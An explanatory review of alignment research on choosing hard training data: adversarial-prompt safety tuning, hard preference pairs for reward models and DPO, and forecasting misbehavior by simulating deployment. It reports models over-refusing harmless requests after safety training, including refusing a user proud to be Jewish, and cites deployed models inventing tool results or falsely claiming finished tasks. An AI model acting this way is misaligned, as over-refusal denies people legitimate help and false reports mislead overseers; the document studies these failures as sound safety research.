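Gupta and colleagues compared five ways of choosing the training data. They trained on each set in a fixed order and reported results at the halfway point:

- Hard: the 1,194 eligible prompts with the highest harmful rates, which go down to 6 failures in 64
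- Random: 1,194 prompts chosen at random from the eligible pool
- Control: 1,194 plain, harmless prompts, with the model's own answers as targets
- Hard-Mixed: the Hard prompts, alternating with 1,194 harmless lookalikes
- Random-Mixed: the Random prompts, alternating with the same lookalikes

The lookalikes come from another part of WildJailbreak and resemble the adversarial prompts, but they ask for nothing harmful. The model answered each candidate four times. Gupta and colleagues kept the prompts that got at least one answer that wasn't a refusal, and used such an answer as the target. A prompt had the same target in every set that included it, so Hard and Random differ only in which prompts they contain.

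The results below are for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on separate test prompts. The harmful prompts and the lookalikes come from WildJailbreak's evaluation set, and the plain harmless prompts come from WildGuardMix.

| Training set | Harmful answers to adversarial prompts | Refusals of harmless lookalikes | Refusals of plain harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
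| Control | 12.8% | 32.4% | 4.7% |
| Hard | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
| Random | 3.1% | 78.6% | 35.7% |
| Control, twice as long | 13.6% | 30.5% | 5.5% |
| Hard-Mixed | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |
| Random-Mixed | 7.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% |

Training on the hardest prompts alone removed about four fifths of the harmful answers, but the model then refused more than four fifths of the harmless lookalikes and nearly a third of plain requests. Refusals rose far less in the Control run, so fine-tuning in general was not the main cause. Selecting the hardest prompts made little difference at this stage. Random did almost as well, and slightly better on the 3-billion-parameter model, with 0.9% harmful answers against 1.1%.

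Adding lookalikes recovered a good part of the lost helpfulness, but the mixed models also gave more harmful answers than the ones trained on adversarial prompts alone. Gupta and colleagues therefore go too far in calling the mixed sets' trade-offs strictly better. Besides being less cautious, Hard-Mixed must be somewhat better at telling the two kinds of prompt apart. A service that sent 68% of requests to the Hard model and the rest to the original one would match Hard-Mixed's 5.1% rate of harmful answers, but it would refuse about 64% of lookalikes instead of 49%.

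When the training data included lookalikes, choosing the hardest prompts reduced harmful answers but increased refusals of lookalikes. Hard-Mixed gave harmful answers 2.8 percentage points less often than Random-Mixed and refused lookalikes 19 points more often. The 3-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern, with 3.4% harmful answers and 66.2% refusals for Hard-Mixed, against 6.8% and 52.4% for Random-Mixed. Gupta and colleagues think the easier adversarial prompts in the random half may teach finer distinctions. Alternatively, the model's acceptable answers to the hardest prompts may have been mostly flat refusals, so the Hard sets had more refusals to imitate. Comparing the target answers in the two halves would help settle this.

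Which mixed model is better depends on how common harmful requests are. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 requests that look like attacks really are harmful. Hard-Mixed would then prevent about 3 more harmful answers than Random-Mixed but refuse 1,881 more harmless requests, or roughly 670 for each additional harmful answer prevented. If half the requests were harmful, that figure would be about 7. A developer can't use the mined prompts to estimate how common harmful requests are, because the proportion of harmful prompts reflects how Gupta and colleagues built the pool.

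Gupta and colleagues found hard prompts by sampling 64 answers to each prompt, but they tested the trained models with greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token and so gives a single fixed answer. A prompt that still produced a harmful answer in one of every ten samples could easily pass this test. The 2.1% is therefore evidence that the Hard model's greedy answers became safer, but rare harmful answers to the same prompts may remain.

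### Training and testing on the same source

WildJailbreak supplied the adversarial prompts and lookalikes for both training and the main test. It is a synthetic dataset of 262,000 prompts with responses, according to *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), which introduced it. Test prompts that are new to a model can still share a style with its training prompts, so some of the improvement may depend on that style.

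Gupta and colleagues also tested on adversarial prompts from WildGuardMix, with less impressive results. The original 8-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers to 3.2% of them, Hard-Mixed to 2.9% and Random-Mixed to 4.4%. Refusals of WildGuardMix's own lookalikes rose from 20.2% to 51.2% with Hard-Mixed and 39.8% with Random-Mixed. Hard-Mixed therefore more than doubled these refusals for almost no gain in safety on this test. However, the longer Control run gave harmful answers 5.0% of the time, so the mined prompts may have offset some damage that fine-tuning does by itself. The smaller model improved more, from 6.5% to 1.8% with Hard-Mixed. WildGuardMix isn't a fully independent test, because the same researchers made both it and WildGuard, one of the three judges.

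Gupta and colleagues tested two small models from the same family. They used a single random seed, so differences of about a point could be noise. The jump in refusals is too large to be noise and appeared in both models. However, the smaller model was worse at separating attacks from lookalikes, and a more capable model might do so more easily.

### Why refusals spread to harmless requests

A harmful request usually contains a lot of harmless wording. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, give the example of a request for help making a video in which actors pose as genuine customers. If training pairs this request with a refusal, the model can learn to associate refusing with the deception, but also with "Can you help me" and "create a video". A dataset of only harmful requests and refusals does not penalize the association with these harmless phrases.

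To test this, they had GPT-4o rewrite harmful training requests to remove the harmful part and keep as much of the rest as possible. A request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening it legally. They used a version of Llama 3 8B that other developers had modified to refuse very little, and it refused 3.6% of the rewritten requests. After SFT on harmful requests alone, it refused all of the rewritten requests and 96.4% of looser paraphrases that dropped many of the details. When harmless examples carried 80% of the weight in training, it refused 71.4% of the rewritten requests and 45.4% of the looser paraphrases.

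Xue and colleagues then compared two sets of harmless examples. The first contained about 22,000 examples from Alpaca, a collection of general instructions, and the second contained 248 examples built from the rewritten requests.

| Test | Before training | With about 22,000 general examples | With 248 matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics problems refused | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
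| Database questions refused | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| Harmless lookalikes refused (OR-Bench) | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench) | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

The matched examples did far better with about a ninetieth of the data, but led to a few more harmful answers. This is evidence that it helps to cover the boundary between harmful and harmless requests, where a large general dataset may contain almost no examples. The result also provides a comparison missing from the self-mined hardness experiment, which couldn't show that lookalikes work better than plain harmless prompts because none of its training sets combined hard prompts with plain harmless ones.

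The size of the advantage is harder to trust. Refusing 96% of school mathematics problems is a severe failure, and a more careful training run with general data might have avoided it. Xue and colleagues also identified refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", a method that can miscount politer or partial refusals. Even with matched examples, the model refused 59% of OR-Bench's lookalikes, about three and a half times as many as before.

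The way developers select lookalikes can leave out the ones that matter most. Gupta and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model refused in 17.5% of its answers to candidate lookalikes. If every prompt had carried that same risk, all four answers would have been refusals for only about one prompt in 1,000. But about 9% of prompts failed the filter because they had no acceptable answer to train on, so the refusals were concentrated on particular prompts. The training data therefore excluded many of the harmless requests that the model refused most consistently, just as it excluded the five adversarial prompts that always succeeded.

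### Over-refusal differs between models

The trade-off between harmful answers and over-refusal varies by model. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured both errors in 21 open-weight models. On OR-Bench, Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.80% of harmless prompts and answered 0.16% of toxic ones harmfully. Llama-3-8B had a similar rate of harmful answers, 0.30%, but refused 11.12% of harmless prompts. Airavata-7B, a Hindi model, did badly on both, refusing 40.70% of harmless prompts and answering 11.70% of toxic ones harmfully.

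Across the 21 models, the correlation between the two error rates was −0.03. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.46 to 0.41, so the errors may still be related. A comparison between models also can't show what happens when a developer trains one model harder on attacks. But some models made few errors of both kinds on the same test, so a model of this size can be safe without heavy over-refusal. Llama-3-8B had a low rate of harmful answers here but a rate of 11.5% on WildJailbreak, which shows that such rates depend heavily on the test prompts. The choice of judge also matters, because the two that Al Hasan and Biswas used agreed well about refusals but often disagreed about which answers were harmful.

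Over-refusal is also more common on some kinds of prompts. On ToxiGen, a dataset of statements about social groups, Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.61% of harmless prompts overall but 16.32% of those that mentioned Jewish people. In one case, a user wrote that they loved their people and were proud to be Jewish, and Llama-3-8B replied that it couldn't provide a response that might seem discriminatory. Training on lookalikes about other subjects could lower the average refusal rate without reducing refusals of prompts like this one.

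## Experiments that select preference pairs by difficulty

Reward models also have hard cases, which are preference pairs where they score the worse answer higher. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, the best earlier open reward model in its comparison, chose correctly on 92.1% of the easy pairs in the RM-Bench benchmark but on 54.0% of the hard pairs, where guessing would score 50%. Researchers disagree about what to do with hard pairs in training data. One team searched for more of them and corrected their labels, while another got better results by discarding the hardest half of its data.

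### What makes a pair hard on RM-Bench

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, built the benchmark from 1,327 prompts about general knowledge, code, mathematics and safety. Each prompt has a right answer and a wrong one, which may differ by a single word. Both answers come in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Pairing every version of the right answer with every version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt:

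- Easy: the right answer has the richer style
- Normal: both answers have the same style
- Hard: the wrong answer has the richer style

For example, a reward model gave 4.48 points to the correct statement that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. It gave 4.47 to the same statement with "entanglement" in place of "superposition", and 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong statement.

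The same prompt appears in all three groups, so the hard pairs aren't hard because of a rare subject. Pairs in which the shorter answer is better aren't rare in training data either. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites a finding that labelers chose the longer answer in 56% to 63% of pairs across open preference datasets. Picking the longer answer therefore works somewhat more often than not, but reward models rely on length more than the data justify. A low score on the hard pairs reveals this bias, which can affect both common and rare requests.

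A rough calculation separates this bias from the ability to recognize a right answer. Suppose that being right adds c to an answer's lead in score, and having the richer style adds s. By the Bradley-Terry formula, accuracy is then

- σ(c + s) on easy pairs
- σ(c) on normal pairs
- σ(c − s) on hard pairs

The table gives estimates of c and s based on the easy and hard accuracies. The first four rows use results from Liu, Zeng and colleagues, and the last uses a reward model that Wang, Donoway and Murfet trained on an older Skywork dataset.

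| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | c (being right) | s (richer style) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 92.1% | 80.0% | 54.0% | 1.31 | 1.15 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% | 1.21 | 1.02 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% | 1.64 | 0.79 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% | 2.67 | 0.81 |
| Gemma 2 9B, older Skywork data | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 0.82 | 1.13 |

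A richer style raised INF-ORM's scores almost as much as correctness did. The best of these newer models has narrowed the gap between easy and hard pairs to about 10 points. Four fifths of its advantage over INF-ORM on hard pairs comes from a larger c, which means it is much better at telling right answers from wrong ones, though it still favors rich formatting. The Gemma model dates from 2026 and does worse than chance on hard pairs, so developers who train on older data still face this problem.

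The formula predicts the normal accuracy of all five models to within two points. It fails for some other models, such as Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, whose normal accuracy of 74.2% is well above the predicted 60%. This may be because a model's bias can differ between subjects.

A high score on hard pairs can be misleading. In tests by Liu, Yao and colleagues, SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct had the highest accuracy on hard pairs among the top 20 models, at 69.4%, but scored only 57.5% on easy pairs. It apparently had the opposite bias, toward plain answers. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) describes a similar pattern in reward models that score several qualities separately. These tended to do poorly on easy and normal pairs but weren't among the worst on hard pairs.

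It is uncertain how well these scores predict the performance of language models trained with the reward models. Liu, Yao and colleagues compared four reward models with language models that other researchers had trained on them. The correlation between the reward models' RM-Bench accuracy and the language models' performance on mathematics, code and safety tasks was 0.55 (p = 0.07).

### How Skywork-Reward-V2 searches for errors

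Skywork-Reward-V2 is a family of eight reward models with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. Liu, Zeng and colleagues trained them with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss and concentrated on improving the data. They collected 40 million preference pairs from over 40 public sources and used 26 million of them for the main models. About a million pairs went through a first stage, which repeated a mining loop for eight rounds:

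1. Annotators check some pairs by hand. A language model has already described each pair: the kind of task, how objective and controversial the choice is, and what a good answer needs. Annotators can consult search engines and other language models, but they make the final decision.
2. The developers train a reward model on pairs that language models have labeled, then test it on the human-checked pairs.
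3. For each human-checked pair, they retrieve similar pairs from a large unverified pool, taking more where the reward model did badly. Similarity depends on the prompt and the description from step 1.
4. Several language models relabel the retrieved pairs by voting. As a guide, they receive up to eight similar pairs that people have already checked.
5. The developers add the results to the training data and begin the next round.

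The number of pairs to retrieve in step 3 depends on p, the probability that the reward model assigns to the choice people made:

- If p is 0.5 or less, retrieve 8 pairs
- If p is above 0.5, retrieve 8 × (1 − p) pairs, rounded up

| p | Reward model's choice | Calculation | Pairs retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Wrong | fixed at 8 | 8 |
| 0.7 | Right | 8 × 0.3 = 2.4 | 3 |
| 0.95 | Right | 8 × 0.05 = 0.4 | 1 |

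The number of retrieved pairs drops sharply at the boundary, from 8 at p = 0.5 to 4 at p = 0.51. The rule also keeps some easy material. Suppose the reward model is wrong on 250 of 1,000 human-checked pairs and right on the other 750, each with p = 0.8. The rule would retrieve 2,000 pairs for the errors and 1,500 for the successes, so errors would account for 57% of the retrieved pairs, up from 25% of the checked ones. This is much less selective than the Hard set in Gupta and colleagues' safety experiment, which contained only the prompts with the highest failure rates.

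The search can start only from errors found on human-checked pairs, so if those pairs include no questions about tenancy law, the reward model's mistakes on tenancy law won't trigger a search. The pool also has gaps. More than 95% of its pairs are in English, and in the labeled part, 73% of the prompts are information-seeking or coding and 0.37% are role playing.

The first stage looked for errors, but the second stage, which supplied most of the 26 million pairs, did almost the reverse. Liu, Zeng and colleagues trained another reward model on human-checked pairs alone. They kept a public pair only if this model agreed with its existing label and either the best first-stage reward model or the language-model judges agreed too. Most of the final training set therefore consists of pairs whose labels at least one trained reward model already accepted, so the full method is far from a pure test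 of training on hard pairs.

### What the ablations tested

An ablation removes or changes one part of a method to measure its contribution. Liu, Zeng and colleagues ran their ablations on the first round of the loop, because repeating all eight rounds for every variant would have taken too long. The scores are averages over several reward-model benchmarks.

When language models filtered the new pairs by themselves, the score rose by only 0.1 points. Human curation raised it by 2.3 points over the starting model. Showing the labeling models similar human-checked examples improved on raw language-model labels by 0.9 points.

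The method uses retrieval twice, in step 3 to search near the reward model's errors and in step 4 to supply examples to the models doing the labeling. The 0.9 points in that last result come from step 4. The new pairs in this ablation were a random sample from the pool, so the experiment didn't test the search in step 3.

A separate ablation compared manual annotation procedures. The starting model scored 71.0. Pairs annotated by people who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the score to 71.4, and pairs annotated by people who also saw the descriptions raised it to 72.1. The full procedure, which included search engines and language models, raised it to 74.2. Each variant used a different subset of pairs, and differences between subsets could account for up to 0.6 points, so the first gain of 0.4 points may be noise.

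Results from an earlier version of the dataset cover all eight rounds. They compare different treatments of the pairs that the developers accumulated.

| Treatment of the pairs | Starting data | After eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtered without human guidance | 71.0 | 74.2 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 79.0 |
| Filtered with human guidance, rejected pairs added with labels reversed | 73.0 | 83.0 |

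Collecting the pairs without changing their labels gained 2.2 points over eight rounds. Filtering them with human guidance gained 8.0, and filtering them and reversing labels judged to be wrong gained 10.0. A developer who copied only the search could expect a much smaller benefit. None of the reported runs used randomly chosen pairs in place of the retrieved ones, so the search's own contribution is unknown. Measuring it would take two runs of the loop with the same number of pairs and the same labeling method, one choosing pairs near errors and the other choosing them at random.

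### Selective DPO and the case for dropping hard pairs

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* that very difficult pairs make a language model worse because they are beyond its capacity. They measured each pair's difficulty by its DPO loss, −log p, where p is the probability that the trained model implicitly gives to the labeled choice. The three values of p in the retrieval table correspond to losses of 0.92, 0.36 and 0.05.

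A model can simply fit the pairs it trains on, so Gao and colleagues calculated each loss with models that hadn't seen the pair. Their method, Selective DPO, has three steps:

1. Split the data randomly into halves, train a model on each half, and use it to calculate losses on the other half. Do this three times, then average the three losses for each pair.
2. Keep the pairs with the lowest losses. For UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, they kept half.
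3. Train a fresh model on these pairs with DPO, from easiest to hardest.

The difficulty ranking seems to hold across training runs, since four models learned 300 test pairs in a similar order over 40 runs. The step at which a model had reliably learned a pair also correlated at about 0.93 with the validation loss. Gao and colleagues got similar results whether they shuffled the easy pairs or ordered them from easiest to hardest, so the benefit came mainly from excluding hard pairs.

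Skywork's rule would add eight neighbors for a pair with p = 0.4, but Selective DPO might well discard that pair, depending on the other losses in the dataset. Dropping the hard half worked well on AlpacaEval 2, which compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo.

| Model and measure | DPO on all pairs | Selective DPO | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, raw win rate | 12.5% | 28.9% | 16.4 |
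| Mistral 7B, corrected for length | 15.1% | 27.1% | 12.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, raw win rate | 15.5% | 25.3% | 9.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, corrected for length | 18.2% | 24.9% | 6.7 |

The gain of 9 to 16 points that Gao and colleagues emphasize is in raw win rates. They acknowledge that Selective DPO tends to produce longer answers, and correcting for length reduces the gains to between 7 and 12 points. They also chose the 50% cutoff after experiments on AlpacaEval 2's prompts, which may inflate the result slightly. But win rates also rose on another test, Arena-Hard, from 10.4% to 17.0% for Mistral and from 15.9% to 24.1% for Llama.

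WPO, a variant of DPO, achieved much of the same improvement by changing the training method instead of the data. It reached length-corrected win rates of 24.4% with Mistral and 23.1% with Llama. Part of the damage from hard pairs may therefore depend on how ordinary DPO handles them.

### Are the hard pairs mislabeled?

Wrong labels could explain why one team benefited from relabeling hard pairs and the other from removing them. A good model assigns a low probability p to a wrong label, so a mislabeled pair looks like a hard one. Such a pair also strongly influences training, because the slope of the DPO loss with respect to the score difference has size 1 − p, which is nineteen times as large at p = 0.05 as at p = 0.95. If the label is wrong, the resulting update moves the score difference in the wrong direction.

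Gao and colleagues tested this explanation on a smaller dataset of about 7,000 pairs. They reversed the labels of the hardest 40% and trained on them, but performance still dropped. They concluded that label noise wasn't the main cause.

Reversing the labels on all the hardest pairs reduces the number of errors only if more than half of those labels were wrong. If 30% of the pairs were mislabeled, reversing every label would leave 70% mislabeled. The test's result is therefore good evidence against the idea that nearly all the hard pairs were mislabeled, but a minority of wrong labels could still have caused much of the harm.

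Their examples suggest such a minority exists. They printed the three pairs with the highest loss and described two as incorrectly labeled. In one, the task was to punctuate a short line about a ferry trip. The rejected answer was just the punctuated line, while the chosen one went on to describe the scenery.

Gao and colleagues also tried reversing only the labels that disagreed with ArmoRM, a reward model. This raised the length-corrected win rate from 15.1% to 15.4% for Mistral and from 18.2% to 19.1% for Llama. Reversing only these labels is a better test because it leaves most good labels alone. But Liu, Zeng and colleagues found that ArmoRM ranked only 55.8% of RM-Bench's hard pairs correctly, so this method may have reversed the wrong labels.

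In the Skywork experiments, label corrections were much more accurate when a better model made them. When an older Skywork reward model chose which labels to reverse, people agreed with 57% of its decisions, little better than chance, but they agreed with 92% when the two first-stage reward models worked together. The failed flipping test and Skywork's success with reversed labels are compatible because the two teams reversed labels with very different accuracy.

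Contradictory labels may also encourage the style bias that RM-Bench measures. Liu, Zeng and colleagues mention that reward models trained on a mix of pairs with opposite preferences tended to learn superficial cues such as text format. They didn't publish figures for this, but it makes sense. If similar content is preferred in one pair and rejected in the next, formatting may be the most consistent signal left.

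### Model capacity, and judging versus writing

Experiments with models of different sizes provide the best evidence that some hard pairs are too difficult, and not merely mislabeled. Gao and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 models on increasing shares of the 7,000-pair dataset, adding pairs from easiest to hardest, and fitted a curve to the win rates. The best share was 64% for the 3-billion-parameter model, 71% for the 7-billion one and 81% for the 14-billion one.

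Label errors don't depend on model size, so the larger models must have either learned something from pairs that hurt the smaller ones or been less affected by the noise. If the best share kept rising at the same rate with each doubling in model size, it would reach 100% at roughly 70 billion parameters. That estimate is very uncertain because it rests on three points, and the share should level off earlier if some labels are wrong. Still, a cutoff that suits a 7-billion-parameter model may discard data that would be useful for a much larger one.

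These experiments used ArmoRM as the judge, so its biases may have influenced which shares performed best. The size of the model that ranks the pairs also matters. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model benefited less from a ranking by 3-billion-parameter models than from its own.

Another difference is that Skywork's models judge finished answers, whereas a model trained with DPO has to write them. A model could learn to recognize a poor translation from Japanese into Filipino well before it could produce a good one. Gao and colleagues tested only DPO and caution that their principle may not carry over to RLHF.

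Hard pairs may therefore help a language model indirectly by improving the reward model that trains it. Liu, Zeng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with reinforcement learning and tested it on four chat benchmarks. After SFT alone, it averaged 33.2. Reinforcement learning with an older 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model lowered this to 31.6, while the new reward model of the same size raised it to 40.9. The new reward model had far more training data and better labels, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from hard pairs.

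### Which abilities go with the discarded pairs

Selective DPO ranks pairs by loss, regardless of why they are difficult, so its cutoff can remove rare kinds of request along with bad labels. Gao and colleagues printed three correctly labeled pairs from around the 60th percentile of difficulty. A 50% cutoff would drop these pairs, which include a request to add an eight-digit number to a fifteen-digit number and a request to translate from Japanese into Filipino.

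The three easiest pairs were ordinary language tasks in which the rejected answer was full of giggling and bouncing. A model can learn to prefer the other answer from tone alone. Three pairs at each level are only illustrations, but they suggest that such a filter could keep pairs that teach tone and discard many that teach arithmetic and less common languages.

Results on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, are consistent with this concern. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the training data came from UltraFeedback.

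| Model | After SFT | DPO on all pairs | Selective DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 40.7 | 30.4 | 14.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 50.6 | 54.8 | 48.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 81.4 | 82.8 | 80.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 41.9 | 44.4 | 43.7 |

Mistral's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 more than doubled with Selective DPO, but its mathematics score fell by half. All four models scored lower in mathematics than after ordinary DPO, although the drop for Gemma was small. Gao and colleagues attribute Mistral's loss partly to the missing hard examples. They also found that the model often gave correct answers in a conversational form that the automatic scorer didn't accept.

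Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% brought Mistral's mathematics score back to 28.6, so a small change in the cutoff can greatly affect one ability. Mathematics has a standard test that can reveal such a change, but a developer who tuned the cutoff by average win rate could lose the model's ability to translate into Filipino without noticing, because too few of the test prompts would involve it.

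### Reweighting pairs instead of dropping them

Developers who know which groups of preference pairs matter can reweight those groups during training without discarding any pairs. One way is to minimize the largest average DPO loss over the groups, which adapts the worst-group objective that Sagawa and colleagues used for classifiers.

Disagreement between labelers complicates training on a worst-group objective. If 95% of labelers agree about each pair in one group, the lowest average loss any model can reach on that group is 0.20. If only 70% agree in another group, the minimum is 0.61. The objective would keep putting weight on the second group even after the model had learned everything it could from that group's labels. Subtracting each group's minimum from its loss would solve the problem, but developers would have to know how much labelers disagree in each group.

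Wang, Donoway and Murfet took a different approach and derived a separate weight for every training pair. They started from the Gemma 2 9B reward model, which scored 42.4% on RM-Bench's hard pairs, and sampled many slightly altered versions of it. For each training pair they then calculated

susceptibility = −Cov(loss on a benchmark split, loss on the pair − average training loss)

If the loss on a training pair rises and falls with the loss on RM-Bench's hard split, giving that pair more weight should improve the model on hard pairs. A new reward model was therefore trained with weights computed to lower the loss on the hard split and raise it on the easy one. The changes below, in percentage points, are averages over five training runs.

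| Basis for the weights | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three difficulty splits | −14.0 | −1.5 | +14.2 | −0.4 | −1.4 |
| Difficulty splits within five subjects | −5.6 | +0.6 | +10.2 | +1.7 | −4.3 |

The first set of weights raised accuracy on the hard split to 56.6% and lowered it on the easy split to 73.6%. In the rough calculation used earlier, the value of a richer style fell from 1.13 to 0.38, and the value of being right fell from 0.82 to 0.65. The reweighted model relied much less on style but was no better at recognizing right answers. By contrast, the best Skywork-Reward-V2 model outperformed INF-ORM mostly because it was better at recognizing right answers.

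RM-Bench isn't an independent test of this method, because the weights came from losses on RM-Bench pairs. RewardBench 2, another reward model benchmark, is a better check on side effects, and accuracy on it fell with both sets of weights.

The first set of weights also caused the reward model's score to collapse on RM-Bench prompts that sound alarming but are harmless, such as a question about killing an enemy in a video game. The right answer to these prompts helps and the wrong one refuses, so the reward model had learned a preference for refusals that could encourage over-refusal. Wang, Donoway and Murfet traced most of the problem to a small class of training pairs and confirmed this with an ablation. They then treated the harmless prompts as a separate subject when calculating the second set of weights. The second set improved the overall RM-Bench score but lost three times as many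 points on RewardBench 2 as the first.

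## Measurement on a representative sample of real conversations

Measuring how often a model fails in ordinary use takes a representative sample of real requests, not hard cases like those in the last two sections. A company with a popular chatbot can draw that sample from its logs. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's logs to forecast how often new models would misbehave, then checked the forecasts after release. They call the method deployment simulation.

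### From old conversations to a forecast

The method has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. For each one, keep the conversation up to and including that message, which they call the prefix, and delete everything after it.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next answer.
3. Search the new answers automatically for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has listed yet.
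4. Add any that turn up to the list, fix a grading procedure for each kind, and count how often it occurs. That rate is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare.

Suppose someone sent GPT-5.2 six messages about a dispute with a landlord, and the third is in the sample. GPT-5.4 receives the first three messages and GPT-5.2's first two replies, then writes its own reply to the third message.

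The new model writes only one reply per conversation, so the method could miss problems that build up over several of its own replies. In preliminary experiments, though, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts.

Williams and colleagues analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026. Roughly 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all "Thinking" versions, which reason before they answer. For GPT-5.4 they tracked 20 categories of misbehavior. Eleven concern harmful content, such as harassment or encouraging emotional dependence, and nine concern the model's conduct, such as inventing tool results or falsely claiming to have finished a task. GPT-5 Thinking graded every answer.

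The sample represents only part of OpenAI's traffic. It includes conversations from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It leaves out Temporary Chats and traffic from OpenAI employees, ChatGPT Enterprise customers, API developers, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. For technical reasons it also leaves out every conversation with an attached file, so a failure such as misreading the decimal comma in an uploaded German lab report can't appear in either the forecast or the check.

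### Why hard prompts misjudge frequency

OpenAI already had a test called Challenging Prompts, made of prompts from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. In the system card (a safety report published with a model) for GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI warns that error rates on these prompts don't represent average traffic. But developers might still hope that if a new model does worse on these prompts, it will also do worse in use.

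Williams and colleagues checked this for nine categories of harmful content across three model changes (GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, and GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4), giving 27 cases in which the real rate rose or fell.

| Change in the real rate | Cases | Simulation got the direction right | Challenging Prompts got the direction right |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5-fold | 13 | 12 | 7 |
| Smaller | 14 | 8 | 9 |
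| All | 27 | 20 | 16 |

Simulation did much better on the large changes and no better on the small ones, where the direction may be mostly noise. Challenging Prompts got six large changes wrong, and three of those involved extremism. None of the four models failed on any of the extremism prompts, so the score stayed at zero and gave no direction, which counts as a miss. Without extremism, simulation got 9 out of 10 large changes right and Challenging Prompts got 7 out of 10. That difference is small and based on few cases, but a test stuck at zero is a real weakness, because the real rate of extremist content went from 0.1 per 100,000 answers to 2.0, then 0.8, then 4.6.

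A hard prompt can expose a failure and still be a poor guide to how often a model fails in use, because the overall failure rate depends on how common each kind of input is. Suppose 10 of every 100,000 requests resemble a known hard prompt. The old model fails on half of those 10 and on one in 10,000 of the rest, which makes about 5 + 10 = 15 failures. The new model fails on only a tenth of the hard requests but on three in 10,000 of the rest, which makes about 1 + 30 = 31 failures. The new model therefore fails about twice as often overall, even though its failure rate on hard prompts has dropped from 50% to 10%.

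In the category of non-violent wrongdoing, where a model helps with illegal conduct such as fraud, GPT-5.2 failed on 7.7% of the Challenging Prompts and GPT-5.4 failed on none. In real use, the rate fell only from 13.2 to 11.4 per 100,000. OpenAI's method of collecting the prompts makes such a gap more likely, because prompts chosen for causing older models to fail can't include failures that first appear in the new model.

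A test score also has to be converted before it can serve as a forecast of a real rate. For each category, Williams and colleagues fitted

log(real rate) = α × log(failure rate on Challenging Prompts) + β

to the three earlier models, which leaves three data points to determine two unknowns. For non-violent wrongdoing in GPT-5.4, the formula gave 0.7 per 100,000. Simulation gave 12.0, very close to the real 11.4. Over the nine categories, simulation had the better forecast in six.

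### A simpler forecast did about as well

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the research, reports a median forecast error of 1.5-fold. If a misbehavior occurs 10 times in 100,000 answers, an error of that size means a forecast of 15 or about 6.7. Forecasts and outcomes had a correlation of 0.91 on a log scale across 60 combinations of category and model.

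That correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehavior are always far more common than others. Per 100,000 answers, GPT-5.4 gave unsafe help with self-harm fewer than 4 times, but 322 times it presented information it had reason to think was false. GPT-5.2's real rates predict GPT-5.4's about as well as the forecast does. Calculated from the published rates for the 20 categories, the correlation with GPT-5.4's rates is about 0.88 for the forecast and 0.87 for GPT-5.2's rates, and the median error is about 1.5-fold for both.

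Williams and colleagues had registered this comparison in advance as their main test. If N is the number of graded answers, K the number with the misbehavior and p the forecast rate, the score for a category is

loss = −[K × ln p + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)] / N

and a lower loss is better. Simulation had the lower loss in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher than that of simply assuming no change. The p-value was 0.66, so the test gave no support to the claim that simulation is more accurate overall.

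The result also changed as the study went on. The table shows the p-values at each stage.

| Forecasts | Against the previous model's rates | Against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Registered on March 6, before GPT-5.4's release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Registered on April 20, with a more realistic simulation | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Final, after corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

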